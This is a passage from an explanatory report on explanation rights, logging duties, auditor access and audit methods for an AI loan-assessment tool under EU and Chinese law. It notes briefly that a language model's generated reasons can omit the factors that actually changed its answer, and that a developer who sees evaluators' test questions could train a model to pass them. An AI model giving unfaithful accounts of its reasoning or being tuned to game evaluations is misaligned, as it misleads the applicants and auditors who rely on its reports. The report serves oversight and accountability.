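- **Content:** "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role in the procedure and of the main elements of the decision.

EU or national law can restrict the right to an explanation in Article 86 of the AI Act, and the right applies only where other EU law doesn't already provide it. AlgoSoc, a research programme on algorithms and society, therefore argues that the article may have limited practical impact alongside the GDPR. That is true of fully automated decisions, but Article 86 is useful because it also covers decisions that officers make with a tool's help, which the GDPR may not.

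For ordinary personal loans, even this advantage is shrinking. Under the EU's 2023 directive on consumer credit, which member states were due to apply from 20 November 2026, borrowers can request a clear explanation and a human review whenever a credit assessment involves automated processing, even if it isn't solely automated. The directive doesn't cover mortgages or decisions outside lending, such as hiring, so Article 86 should matter more for those.

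The start date for the right to an explanation is unclear. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 86* gives 2 August 2026, the date in the original Act, and the Digital Omnibus didn't postpone it, so formally the right already applies.

If an applicant requested an explanation under Article 86 today, a bank could object on two grounds. The first is that a system counts as high-risk only under the Act's classification rules, which don't apply yet. The second is that the exemption for systems already in service covers the bank's tool until its design changes significantly. The applicant could reply that Article 86 refers directly to the list in Annex III and that legislators chose not to postpone the article. The bank's position looks stronger, because a right that covers only high-risk systems is hard to apply before the rules that define them. But no court has ruled on the point, so a cautious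 bank would answer the request.

### Whether the GDPR's rules are about to change

The European Commission proposed rewriting Article 22 in November 2025, as part of the Digital Omnibus package that contained the changes to the AI Act. EDRi, a network of digital rights groups, compares the two texts in *Analysis of the proposed changes to the GDPR, article by article* (2026). The proposal would replace the right not to be subject to automated decisions with a statement that such decisions are permitted only in certain cases. It would also let a company rely on the contract exception even if a person could have made the decision.

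EDRi opposes both changes, arguing that they would normalise automated decisions in areas such as employment and finance. The new structure would probably matter less than it seems, because under SCHUFA the article is already a prohibition with exceptions. The contract wording would matter more, because an applicant can currently argue that automation isn't "necessary" for a loan that an officer could have assessed, and the amendment would remove that argument.

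None of this is law yet, and Article 22 keeps its original wording until the Council, which represents the member states, and the European Parliament agree. EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) found that an early Council compromise text appeared to have dropped the restructuring of Article 22. The member states agreed their negotiating position on 21 October, according to the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026). Parliament should settle its own in February 2027, according to Rudl's *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (2026).

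A less prominent amendment could affect the refused applicant sooner. Applicants must make an access request to get an explanation under Article 15(1)(h), and the Commission wants to let controllers refuse people who abuse such requests "for purposes other than the protection of their data". KIberblick's *Daten-Omnibus* (2026) reports that the member states also want to make refusals easier, though it isn't clear by how much. The Council of the EU's *Mandate for negotiations with the European Parliament* (2026), a draft from June, gives an example of abuse in which someone offers to withdraw a request in return for a benefit.

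Few people would defend that behaviour. But an applicant who wants evidence for a discrimination claim is arguably also pursuing a purpose other than data protection, and a bank facing such a claim would have good reason to argue this.

### The explanation rights in China

Article 24 of China's Personal Information Protection Law, in force since November 2021, requires organisations to ensure that their automated decision-making is transparent and its results are fair. They must not use it to give people unreasonably different prices or other terms. If an automated decision has a major impact on someone's rights and interests, that person can demand an explanation from the organisation and refuse to accept a decision made solely by automated means.

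The right to refuse applies only to decisions made "solely" by automated means, but the provision on explanations doesn't use that word. An applicant in mainland China could therefore ask for an explanation even if an officer had some part in rejecting the application. The bank could object that the law defines automated decision-making as a program both analysing the person and making the decision. The law doesn't specify what an explanation must contain, and it has no equivalent of the CJEU's requirement to explain what the controller "actually applied".

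The 2022 rules on recommendation algorithms also require providers of online services to publish the basic principles, purposes and main operating mechanisms of their algorithms. If an algorithm has a major impact on users' rights and interests, the provider must explain it in accordance with the law and bear the corresponding liability. The loan tool probably falls outside these rules, because the applicant isn't a user of an online service when bank staff run the tool internally.

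Courts have started to demand explanations, though not always under these provisions. In a case the Beijing Internet Court publicised in September 2025, a platform penalised a user after its software classified a post as unlabelled AI-generated text. The user denied it and sued. The court ruled for the user because the platform, which controlled the algorithm, had neither proved its finding nor adequately explained it. The dispute concerned the contract between platform and user, so it isn't a direct precedent for Article 24, but it shows that courts can enforce explanation in practice by ruling against a company that can't justify its algorithm's result.

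### Counterfactuals from a simple score

What a good explanation looks like is easiest to see with a formula. Suppose the bank's tool is not a language model but a simple score, with income in thousands of euros a month:

score = 20 + 10 × income − 15 × missed payments

The pass mark is 40. An applicant who earns 3 and has missed one payment scores 20 + 30 − 15 = 35, so the bank refuses the loan.

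A counterfactual explanation describes a change to the applicant's data that would have changed the result. This applicant is 5 points short, and there are two simple ways to make them up:

- With an income of 3.5, the score would be 20 + 35 − 15 = 40, a pass.
- With no missed payment, the score would be 20 + 30 = 50, also a pass.

An applicant who is told that a higher income would win the loan may be able to earn more or add a partner's income to the application. An applicant who is told that the loan would also be granted without the missed payment can't undo that payment, but can have the bank's record corrected if it is wrong, and so win the loan. If the bank mentioned only income, its explanation would be true but would hide the applicant's better ground for a challenge.

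Counterfactuals can also leave out data that the tool used. If the formula deducted 2 points for living in a certain postcode, moving house would raise this applicant's score from 33 to 35, and the bank would still refuse. A letter listing only single changes that lead to approval would therefore omit the postcode. After *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, the bank would still have to disclose it, because the applicant must be able to understand which data went into the decision.

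### Splitting the gap, and Shapley values

Another kind of explanation divides the result among the factors. Suppose that the average applicant earns 3.2 and has missed 0.2 payments, for a score of 20 + 32 − 3 = 49. The refused applicant scored 35, which is 14 points lower. The formula shows where these points went:

- Income: 10 × (3.0 − 3.2) = −2
- Missed payments: −15 × (1 − 0.2) = −12

The missed payment therefore accounts for most of the gap. The method is exact here because each factor adds or subtracts points independently of the other.

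Most models are more complicated. Suppose the bank deducts 6 more points from anyone who earns less than 3.1 and has missed at least one payment. The applicant now scores 29, while the average applicant still scores 49 because neither condition applies to them. The gap is 20 points, and 6 of those points come from the two factors in combination.

One way to divide them is to turn the average applicant into the refused one, a factor at a time. If income changes first, it costs 2 points, and the missed payment then costs 12 + 6 = 18. If the missed payment comes first, it costs 12, and income then costs 2 + 6 = 8. Neither order is more correct, so the method takes the average:

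| | Income | Missed payments | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income changes first | −2 | −18 | −20 |
| Missed payments change first | −8 | −12 | −20 |
| Average (Shapley value) | −5 | −15 | −20 |

The mathematician Lloyd Shapley devised this calculation in 1953 to divide the gains of a group among its members. For *n* factors, the Shapley value of factor *i* is

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

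The sum runs over every set S of the other factors, including the empty set, and |S| is the number of factors in S. The term v(S) is the score when the factors in S have the applicant's values and the rest have their average values. The last bracket is therefore what factor *i* adds to the score once the factors in S have changed, and the fraction is the share of all orders in which the factors in S, and no others, change before *i*.

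Shapley proved that no other method meets four conditions at once. The shares must add up to the whole gap, factors with identical effects must get equal shares, a factor that never changes the score must get zero, and if a model adds two scores together, each factor's share of the total must be the sum of its shares of the two scores. These properties are useful to a bank that has to justify its answer. With 20 factors there are more than a million sets to score, so software usually estimates the shares from a sample of sets.

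The result also depends on what the score is compared with. If the bank compared the original score with that of the average approved applicant, who has an income of 4 and 0.1 missed payments, the gap would be 23.5 points, with 10 from income and 13.5 from missed payments. Income's share of the gap would rise from 14 to 43 percent, although the applicant and the formula stayed the same. A bank could pick whichever comparison makes its refusal look better, so the explanation should always include the comparison used.

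For the original formula, the bank could satisfy the different rights with quite short answers:

| Right | Trigger | What the bank could write |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 15(1)(h) | A request after a solely automated decision with serious effects | "We used your income and missed payments. You would have passed with an income of €3,500, or with no missed payment." |
| AI Act, Article 86 | A request after a decision based on the output of an Annex III system | "Our tool recommended refusal. An officer read your file and agreed, mainly because of the missed payment." |
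| Personal Information Protection Law, Article 24 | A request after an automated decision with a major impact | "Our system scored your application at 35. The pass mark is 40." |

The last answer is the least helpful, but nothing in Article 24 clearly requires more.

### What changes with a language model

Both methods are hard to apply to the bank's real tool, which reads a loan file and writes a recommendation. The formula had two inputs, but a loan file may contain thousands of words from payslips, bank statements and letters, and any of those words could affect the recommendation. It isn't obvious whether a factor should be a word, a sentence, a whole document, or something the model infers, such as the applicant's ethnicity from a name and a postcode.

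Calculating Shapley values requires such a list and an average applicant, but ten thousand letters can't be averaged. The bank could delete passages and see how the recommendation changes, but the model might react to the gaps, since a file with half its pages missing may look suspicious.

Counterfactuals remain more usable with a language model, because the bank can change the income in the file from €3,000 to €3,500 and run the tool again. It has to make the change everywhere, or the payslips will contradict the application form. It also has to repeat the run, because a language model that picks its words partly at random may recommend approval once and refusal the next time. Unlike with the formula, approval at €3,500 doesn't guarantee approval at €3,600.

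The tool's own paragraphs of reasons are fluent and specific to the case, but they are generated text too, and experiments have found that such reasons can leave out factors that changed the answer. If the bank copied them into its letter, it would be describing a procedure that it may not have "actually applied". Dun & Bradstreet Austria got into difficulty over an explanation that didn't fit its result. A false explanation from the bank would be harder to notice because it would fit the result.

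The bank can avoid much of this problem by using the language model only to extract the income and missed payments from the documents, and letting the formula decide. The bank can then explain the formula exactly, and the applicant can check the two figures against their own payslips and statements. The bank loses whatever else the model might have found in the file, but that loss will often be worth accepting when the bank must be able to explain the decision.

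### May an unexplainable model decide at all?

Some people draw a stronger conclusion from these judgments, namely that the law already bars language models from making such decisions. The argument for fully automated decisions in the EU goes like this:

1. People have a right to an explanation of an automated decision that seriously affects them.
2. The complexity of the system doesn't excuse the controller from giving one.
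3. Nobody can explain how a language model reached a particular decision.
4. A controller that can't explain such decisions may not let the system make them.

After *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, it is settled that people have a right to an explanation and that complexity doesn't excuse withholding one. The argument doesn't apply to decisions in which an officer plays a real part, because Article 22 doesn't cover them. It also fails under Article 86, which requires an explanation of the main elements of the decision and the system's role. A bank can describe those without knowing how the model computes its output. *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), by the European consumer organisation BEUC, argues that explanations under Article 86 must let consumers effectively challenge the decision. This reading fits the article's purpose, but the wording doesn't clearly require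 it.

The bank can partly explain a language model's decision, although nobody can give a complete account of how billions of weights produced it. The CJEU didn't ask for a complete account, and even rejected a detailed description of every step. It accepted that telling people how different data would have changed the result could be enough, and the bank can find that out by rerunning the tool on edited files. The bank can't easily establish that it has found every piece of data that mattered. A bank that has tested its tool thoroughly can still give an honest, partial explanation, but one that only forwards the model's reasons can't know whether its explanation is true.

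Although the GDPR doesn't expressly ban unexplainable systems, it supports the argument that a bank may not use a system whose decisions it can't explain. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the bank must give applicants a way to contest an automated decision, and the CJEU held that this right doesn't fully serve its purpose if they can't understand the reasons. A bank that can't give reasons is therefore failing to provide a safeguard that its permission to automate depends on. Data-protection authorities can also order a company to stop processing data unlawfully.

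Human decisions are opaque too, as defenders of opaque tools usually point out. A loan officer may refuse an applicant out of prejudice and sincerely believe the applicant's debts were the reason. But this doesn't help the bank much, because Article 22 deliberately puts extra conditions on decisions made by machines. An opaque tool can also repeat the same mistake in every branch.

Companies also object that an explanation would reveal trade secrets, which is a reasonable concern when the formula is simple. For example, the bank might write to one refused applicant that an income of 3.5 is just enough with one missed payment, and to another that 2.0 is just enough with none. A competitor who saw both letters and guessed that the score was linear could draw the bank's entire pass line.

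The CJEU rejected any general exemption for business secrets. A company that considers the information secret must give it to the data-protection authority or the court, which weighs the interests in that case and decides how much the applicant may see. The CJEU also held that the GDPR does not allow provisions like Austria's, which generally denied access when it would compromise a business secret.

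Confidential disclosure works well when a company knows the reason for a decision but won't reveal it. A credit agency, for example, can hand over its formula, which an expert can read in an afternoon. The procedure works badly for a language model, because the bank using it may not know the reason either. A judge with a copy of the weights would still not know why the model refused the applicant, and the bank might not have the weights to hand over, because they belong to the developer.

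The argument for letting a language model make fully automated loan decisions holds only if one of the exceptions in Article 22 of the GDPR applies and the bank can truthfully say which data mattered and what would have changed the result. Many banks probably couldn't do this today. The argument is even weaker in China, because Article 24 of the Personal Information Protection Law lets a person refuse a solely automated decision but sets no standard for explanations.

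Even a bank willing to test its tool can explain a refusal only if it can reproduce the decision. If an applicant asks in March why they were refused in November, the bank needs the applicant's file as the model received it, the instructions given with it, and the version of the model used for the decision.

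## The records and access an auditor needs

From 2 December 2027, the AI Act will require the bank to keep logs of how its loan tool operates. The Act doesn't list what these logs must contain, so an auditor checking a particular refusal will depend partly on what the bank chose to record. The auditor will also depend on how much access the bank and the developer must give to the tool and its underlying model.

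### Logging duties in the AI Act

According to the Future of Life Institute's *Article 12* page, a high-risk system must be able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime. The records must help identify risks and substantial changes to the system, let the provider monitor it after release, and let the deployer monitor its daily operation.

The article lists minimum log contents only for remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd against a database. Those logs must show when each use began and ended, which database the system searched, which input led to a match and who verified the result. For credit scoring, the article requires traceability "appropriate to the intended purpose" of the system. A bank could argue that timestamps and error messages are enough, because explaining individual decisions isn't one of the stated purposes of logging, but it is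 hard to see how a lender could monitor a tool for discrimination without keeping the files the tool assessed.

Article 19, reproduced on the law firm Mishcon de Reya's *Article 19* page, requires providers to keep the logs for at least six months. Article 26 sets the same minimum for deployers, according to the European Commission's *Article 26* page. Other laws, especially on data protection, can change this period. Banks must keep the logs with the documentation that financial services law already requires, so they may have to keep them longer.

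Six months is a short time to keep records that someone may need to challenge a decision. If an applicant is refused in November and first suspects discrimination in June, the company may already have lawfully deleted the evidence. The general-purpose AI code sets a ten-year retention period for documentation, so the description of a model can remain on file many years after the records of decisions made with it are deleted.

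Both duties cover only logs under the company's control. If the loan tool sends each file to a model on the developer's servers, the developer may have the only record of which build of the model processed it. The developer is neither the provider nor the deployer of the loan tool, so neither article requires it to keep that record. The bank would have to secure the record by contract.

A written retention policy is not enough either. *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss*, published by the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, warns that most mid-sized companies have such a policy but often can't prove that it covers the AI system in question or that anyone knows how to retrieve the system's logs.

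### The European logging standards

Technical standards are supposed to fill in the detail. The European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC put a draft logging standard, prEN 18229-1, out for comment in May 2026. CEN-CENELEC's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026) groups the events to log by purpose, much as Article 12 does, and has separate requirements for protecting logs and for continually reassessing which events to record. It refers to the international standard ISO/IEC 24970 for much of its technical basis. In June, Smith (2026) noted in *Two standards, one architecture* that neither standard was final.

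*EU AI Act* (2025), by the German engineering association VDE, summarises an earlier draft of the international standard. Under that draft, normal operation, automated checks and human intervention all trigger logging. The entries include error codes, failed operations, retries, timestamps and, where privacy permits, user IDs. Such a log would help an engineer find out why a system crashed, but it would be much less useful to an applicant refused because of their postcode, since that kind of refusal produces no error code.

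The European standard could be finished fairly quickly. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC's Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) describes a temporary shortcut that lets a draft skip the final vote if it gets a positive result at the comment stage. The committee then addresses the comments in the next version, so companies may have to work with a standard that has known defects. A standard creates a presumption of conformity only after the Commission cites it in the EU's Official Journal. Ingenieros.es' *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada* reports that the Commission announced the first such citation for high-risk systems on 19 October 2026, for a standard on quality management.

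Even a complete technical log may miss the most important part of the process, which is how people worked with the AI. *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues that recording inputs, outputs, model versions and errors is not enough to satisfy Article 12 when people and AI work together, because many serious failures come from unclear roles and poor oversight. In the bank's case, the log would not show whether the loan officer read the payslips or clicked "agree" after ten seconds, because the output would be the same.

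This is a good reason to record the officer's actions, but a weaker argument that the law requires it. Article 12 concerns how the system functions, and a company could reply that its employees aren't part of the system. Staff may also object to a log of how long they spend on each file.

### Log retention in China

Six months is also a common minimum for keeping logs in China. Under the Labelling Measures, a provider that gives a user content without a visible label must log who received it and keep that log for at least six months. The Cybersecurity Law sets the same minimum for the network logs of online services.

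The Personal Information Protection Law requires an organisation that uses personal information for automated decisions to first assess the impact on the people concerned, and to keep the assessment and a record of the processing for at least three years. This duty can cover the loan tool, which is outside the Interim Measures. But none of these provisions clearly requires the bank to save the exact text that the model received, and nobody can reconstruct the recommendation without it.

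### What to keep for one loan recommendation

For a tool built on a language model, a usable record would contain at least the following:

| Record | Sample entry | What an auditor can check with it |
|---|---|---|
| Model version | "Developer's release of 2 October, bank's training build 14" | Whether today's tool is the one that assessed the applicant |
| Instructions | The full standing text that the bank's software sends with each file | Whether the bank told the model to consider something improper |
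| Applicant's file | The exact text after conversion from scanned pages | Whether the software misread a payslip |
| Retrieved documents | "Lending policy, version 7, pages 12 to 15" | Which rules the model had in its input |
| Tool calls | "Credit agency query, 10:42. Reply: one missed payment" | Whether outside data was wrong |
| Sampling settings | "Temperature 0.7, seed 4412" | How much chance affected the wording and the result |
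| Output | The recommendation, the reasons and any intermediate text | What the officer saw |
| Human action | "Officer 31 opened two of nine documents and agreed after four minutes" | Whether a person really made the decision |

Tool calls are requests that the model sends to other software, such as a credit agency's database. Temperature controls how often the model picks a less likely token. The seed is the starting number for the software's random choices, and the same seed normally produces the same sequence.

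Storing these records costs little. If the text for one application takes up 100 kilobytes, 100,000 applications a year take up 10 gigabytes, which fits on a phone. Privacy is a stronger objection to keeping them, because they combine details of people's income, debts and sometimes health problems. The bank needs to set a deletion date and strictly limit who can read them.

The bank could also alter a record after a complaint. To make such changes detectable, its software can compute a hash of each record together with the hash of the previous one, and send the latest hash to an outside party every day. If anyone later changes an old record, the recomputed hashes will no longer match the one the outside party holds. The method can't show that the record was accurate in the first place.

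### Why a replay may give another answer

An auditor with a complete record can rerun the file through the same model and still get a different recommendation. The simplest reason is sampling, in which the model chooses each token partly at random.

Turning sampling off, so that the software always picks the most likely token, doesn't always make the output repeatable, because computers round numbers. Suppose a machine keeps only three significant digits and has to add 100, 0.4 and 0.4. If it starts with 100 + 0.4, it rounds the result to 100, and adding the other 0.4 gives 100 again. If it starts with 0.4 + 0.4, it gets 0.8, then 100.8, which it rounds to 101. Real chips keep more digits, but a language model performs billions of additions for each token, and a busy server may group them differently from a quiet one. The tiny differences matter only when the two most likely tokens are almost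 equally likely, but if the model picks the other token, everything it writes afterwards can change.

Since the decision, the credit agency may also have corrected an entry, the bank may have revised its lending policy, or the developer may have withdrawn the old model. A bank that wants to rerun past decisions would be wise to agree in its licence with the developer how long each model version will stay available.

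A single replay therefore proves little. If the tool recommends refusal in 70 percent of runs on a file, three replays will all end in refusal only about one time in three (0.7³ ≈ 0.34), so an approval on replay doesn't show that the bank falsified its log. A better test is to run the file a hundred times and report the share of refusals. For this applicant, the auditor would probably find that the result depended heavily on chance, which is a serious criticism of the tool even if the log is perfect.

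### What each level of access can establish

An auditor who can only send files to the tool and read its answers can measure error rates and check whether changing a postcode changes the recommendation. But the auditor can't see hidden instructions or filters, and the company could replace the model between tests or treat the auditor's account differently. Rare faults are also easy to miss. If one file in 10,000 contains wording that triggers a wrong refusal, a random sample of 1,000 files has less than a 10 percent chance of including such a file.

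Access to some internal data can make the same tests much more efficient. This level of access might include the instructions, the retrieved documents, the model's intermediate text and the probabilities it assigned to each token. Suppose the tool writes its recommendation before its reasons, and a new postcode raises the probability of "refuse" from 48 to 55 percent. An auditor who can read the probabilities sees the change after running each file once, while one who sees only the answers would need about 390 runs of each file for a difference of that size to be statistically significant at the usual 95 percent level.

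An auditor who has the model's full weights can run it on a separate computer, where the company can't watch the tests or change the version. The auditor can also examine and alter the model's internal computation. But the weights don't include the bank's instructions or lending policy, so testing the model alone could miss a fault in the bank's software.

Documents and staff provide evidence that testing cannot. Internal emails might show that an engineer warned about the tool's treatment of self-employed people and that a manager released it anyway. Training records can show that the old loan files came mostly from one region. But staff may be mistaken about how the model behaves, so an auditor also needs enough access to the model to test what they say.

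### National supervisors and notified bodies

Under the European Commission's *Article 74*, the financial supervisor that oversees the loan tool can get full access to the documentation and the training, validation and testing data if that access is relevant and necessary for its task. It can get the source code only if it needs the code to assess compliance with the high-risk requirements and other tests and checks have not settled the question.

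The general EU regulation on product inspections also lets authorities acquire products under a cover identity and reverse-engineer them, and the AI Act allows them to do this remotely. A supervisor could pose as an ordinary customer to test a public chatbot without giving the company a chance to prepare its answers.

Article 74 doesn't mention weights. A developer could argue that weights aren't source code, especially since the Commission's newer rules on general-purpose models list the two separately. This reading fits the article's wording better. A supervisor could reply that source code without weights reveals almost nothing about how a language model decides, and including weights does fit the article's purpose better.

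The supervisor's main difficulty may be that the bank doesn't have information about the underlying model. Under the European Commission's *Article 75*, an authority that can't finish its investigation without this information, despite all appropriate efforts to get it, can ask the AI Office to enforce access. Within 30 days, the office must pass on whatever information it considers relevant.

Notified bodies, the independent organisations that assess certain high-risk systems before release, have a clearer right to see the model. Under the European Commission's *Annex VII*, they can examine the data sets, demand more evidence and run their own tests if the provider's are unsatisfactory. As a last resort, they can access the trained model, "including its relevant parameters". They also carry out periodic audits and can visit the premises where the provider develops the system. No notified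 body will use these powers on the bank's loan tool, however, because the bank will assess the tool itself.

The AI Office has wider investigative powers over the systems it supervises, such as a developer's own chatbot. The Future of Life Institute's *Article 75a* page lists inspecting business premises, copying records and questioning staff. The office can also appoint outside auditors and order a company to retain data, provide access to its system and explain it. Retention orders may be especially useful, because a company could otherwise delete its logs after six months, even during an investigation.

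### The Commission's access to general-purpose models

The Commission can also investigate the model behind the loan tool. *Article 91* of the EU AI Act lets it request the developer's documentation and any other information it needs to assess compliance. If that information isn't enough, or if the Commission wants to investigate a systemic risk, *Article 92* lets the AI Office evaluate the model after consulting the AI Board.

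The details are in the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), in force since 10 August 2026. Article 2 requires each access decision to specify the technical means and the deadline. The access must suit the purpose of the evaluation, and can include:

- queries through a programming interface
- source code and weights
- the servers that host the model
- the ability to inspect and change the system's state while it is running
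- every level of access that the developer's own employees have

The developer must not impose technical limits that materially obstruct the evaluation. The Commission can also require the developer to switch off logging that would reveal what the evaluators are doing. Otherwise, the developer could see the test questions and train the next version to answer them.

Articles 3 and 4 cover outside experts. The Commission can choose them through an open call, from a standing list, from the AI Act's scientific panel or through ordinary procurement. It must consider whether an expert shares owners, managers, staff or resources with a provider. It must also consider whether the expert has had a contract with the provider under evaluation, or with any other provider, during at least the previous 12 months.

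Such contracts don't automatically disqualify an expert. A strict ban might leave too few candidates, since many people with the necessary skills have worked for a large developer. But an evaluator who hopes for another contract has a reason to be lenient, so the rule's effect will depend heavily on how the Commission applies it. Developers can object to an expert, but the Commission can dismiss the expert on that basis only if the objection "manifestly and unequivocally" proves that the expert doesn't meet the criteria.

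The remaining articles mostly govern proceedings that can end in a fine. A developer gets at least 21 days to answer preliminary findings, and the answer can be no longer than 50 pages. In urgent cases, the Commission can order interim measures before it opens proceedings, and can keep a model off the market.

The AI Office began enforcement in August by sending its first formal requests for information. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reported in November that the Commission had questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents. It isn't clear whether the Commission asked those questions under Article 91 or informally. Either way, requesting information is a much smaller step than demanding a model's weights.

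Banks and applicants can't use these powers themselves, but they can complain. A bank whose developer withholds required documentation can use the channel described in the European Commission's *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (2026). PPC Land's *EU AI Office opens three complaint routes covering Google and Meta systems* describes a separate route for complaints about systems under the AI Office's exclusive supervision. An applicant would have to complain about the loan tool to the national authority instead.

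Even a successful complaint about the model might not help with a particular loan, because the Commission evaluates whether the developer complies with the Act and whether the model poses systemic risks. The developer could comply and the model could pose no systemic risks, while the bank's instructions still made the tool unfair.

### External evaluators and yearly platform audits

Developers that signed the safety chapter of the general-purpose AI code have promised to bring in qualified independent evaluators to test models with systemic risk, even without an order. Exceptions apply, for instance, if the model is similar to one already shown to be safe, or if the developer searches early and finds no suitable evaluator.

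After release, signatories must also give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to the most capable version of the model and to the version with the fewest safeguards. If the model writes out intermediate reasoning, the evaluators must be able to see that too. Developers can provide access through a programming interface or at their premises, so evaluators don't necessarily get the weights. The evaluators look for systemic risks, so they would have little reason to examine how a bank uses the model for lending.

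The EU's Digital Services Act also requires some online platforms and search engines to pay for an independent audit every year. The rule applies to those that have at least 45 million monthly users in the EU and that the Commission has designated as very large. AI answers inside a designated search engine are therefore part of a service that auditors already examine. A separate chatbot needs an audit under the Act only if the Commission designates it too. ChatGPT is large enough to be designated, since OpenAI reported about 120 million monthly EU users of its search function for the six months to September 2025.

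These audits check whether a platform meets its duties under the Digital Services Act, such as assessing and reducing systemic risks. They don't establish why a model gave a particular answer, and the bank's chatbot is far too small to need one.

### Inspectors, auditors and courts in China

Article 19 of the Interim Measures requires providers to explain their training data and algorithms to inspectors and to give them the necessary technical and data support. The article doesn't mention weights or source code, but "necessary" support could include either. Chinese inspectors don't have to exhaust other methods first, whereas EU supervisors must do so before they can see source code. The inspectors' power under Article 19 covers the public chatbot but not the internal loan tool.

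Personal-information audits can cover the loan tool. Under CAC rules in force since 1 May 2025, organisations that process the personal information of more than 10 million people must audit their compliance at least every two years. Smaller organisations must also audit their compliance regularly but can choose a reasonable interval. An organisation can do the audit itself or hire a specialist firm.

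Regulators can order an outside audit if they find serious risks, if the processing may harm many people, or if a data breach affects at least 1 million people (100,000 if the data is sensitive). The organisation must support the auditors and pay for their work. The audit guidelines cover the transparency of automated decisions and the fairness of their results, so they are more relevant to a refused applicant than the filing procedure for chatbots. But an auditor could find that the bank has the right procedures without testing how its model treats different groups.

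Courts are a third route. MLex's *China top court issues first AI dispute guidelines, leaves copyright questions open* (2026) reports that the Supreme People's Court published a 24-article opinion on 7 September. In *China sets a judicial benchmark for AI disputes*, the lawyer Zhao says the opinion creates no new law but has considerable practical authority over how courts apply existing law.

The opinion makes ordinary fault liability the general rule for harm caused by AI. The Hangzhou court applied the same standard. To judge fault, courts should consider the system's autonomy, technological transparency and risks, the company's precautions, and how well the parties could foresee and control the harm.

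A bank might argue that it couldn't foresee a defect hidden in an opaque model. The applicant could answer that the bank chose that model for a decision that seriously affects people. The applicant has the better argument if the bank could have used a simple formula. But the applicant still has to prove that the bank was at fault, and the bank holds most of the evidence.

The opinion deals more directly with the imbalance in copyright cases, where one side controls the evidence. A developer that denies infringement may have to produce evidence about its training-data sources, its training records and how the model operates. Zhao concludes that careful records may help companies in court as well as with regulators. A borrower who is refused a loan can't rely on this rule, although the reason for it applies just as well to loans.

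The different powers compare as follows:

| Who | What they can examine | Deepest access | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU financial supervisor | The bank's loan tool | Data sets and source code | Source code only after other checks fail |
| Notified body | Certain high-risk systems, not the loan tool | Trained model and relevant parameters | Only after other reasonable means fail |
| AI Office, under Article 75a | Systems it supervises, such as a developer's own chatbot | Access to the system, its source code, premises and staff | Same conditions for source code |
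| Commission, under Articles 91 and 92 | General-purpose models | Weights and everything employees can access | Must concern compliance or systemic risk |
| Evaluators under the code | Signatories' models with systemic risk | Version with the fewest safeguards, with its reasoning text | Voluntary commitment by the developer |
| Chinese inspectors | Public generative services | "Necessary" technical and data support | Doesn't cover internal tools |
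| Chinese compliance auditors | Processing of personal information | Records and systems relevant to the audit | Focus on data protection |
| Chinese courts | The facts of a dispute | Training records in copyright cases | Someone has to sue |

### Trade secrets and the risk of theft

Developers have good reasons to worry about giving auditors deep access. Competitors could save a lot of money by copying a model's weights, and someone who stole them could remove the safeguards. A leaked copy can't be recalled. Each copy held by a regulator or a small team of experts gives thieves another target, and it may be less secure than the developer's own.

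Confidentiality rules reduce the risk but can't remove it. Article 78 of the AI Act requires authorities to protect trade secrets and source code, request only strictly necessary data and delete it when they no longer need it. Outside experts who evaluate models for the Commission must also maintain security protocols, which the Commission must assess before appointing them. In China, Article 19 forbids inspectors to disclose trade secrets or personal information, which protects a provider against leaks to competitors but not against the state's own use of the information.

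The European Commission also has a procedure for handling secrets in its case files. A developer facing a fine has a right to see the evidence, which may include a competitor's documents. Normally, only named outside lawyers, economists and technical experts can read the unredacted versions, and they must not share the contents with their client. A company that claims secrecy may have to justify the claim for each document and supply a redacted copy. If it doesn't, the Commission can treat the information as not confidential.

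The best protection against theft is probably to avoid copying the weights. Evaluators can work on the developer's servers, with the same access as its employees, and take away only their results. The Regulation allows this, since it lists internal access and access to the hosting infrastructure alongside access to weights. But the evaluators then depend on equipment that the developer controls.

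This arrangement also conflicts with the Commission's power to switch off logging. The logs would reveal the test questions to the developer, but they could also reveal that someone was copying the weights. The Regulation allows the Commission to disable logging only as far as the integrity and confidentiality of the evaluation require, but doesn't specify how the developer should detect theft in the meantime. An independent party could hold the logs under seal and open them only if there were signs of a breach.

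## Testing how a model decides

An auditor who has the bank's records and access to its loan tool still has to decide what to test and which results count as a failure. Neither the AI Act nor the Interim Measures prescribes a test for unfair decisions. Auditors adapted their best method from studies of human employers, in which researchers send out job applications that differ only in the applicant's name.

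### Checking paperwork, outputs and causes

In the cheapest kind of audit, the auditor only checks that the bank has a technical file, a risk register and signed test reports, and that these documents are consistent. The auditor never runs the tool, so it can pass even if it makes bad recommendations.

An audit of outputs measures what the tool recommends. It might find that the tool wrongly recommends refusal for 9 percent of creditworthy applicants born abroad and 5 percent of other creditworthy applicants. The bank should worry about that gap, but the figures don't show what caused it. The two groups may differ in income, debts or how well the software reads their payslips.

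To test what causes a recommendation, the auditor changes only one thing and runs the tool again. If changing only the applicant's name reliably changes the recommendation, the name made the difference. Researchers with access to the weights can also make such changes inside the model.

### The steps of an audit

For the loan tool, an audit of decisions could go like this:

1. Fix the criterion, for example that an applicant's apparent origin must not change the recommendation.
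2. Define the cases that the result should hold for, such as all personal loan applications since January, and draw a random sample of them.
3. Choose the tests that fit the criterion.
4. Set the error rates, meaning how often the auditor will accept a false alarm and how large a fault the tests must be able to find.
5. Run the tests on the version that loan officers use, with the bank's own instructions and lending policy.
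6. Report every result, including the tests that found nothing, with the date and the model version.

An auditor who picks the criterion after seeing the results can nearly always find one that the tool meets. China's security standard for generative AI services offered to the public sets its pass marks in advance, but they apply to answers, not to decisions about people.

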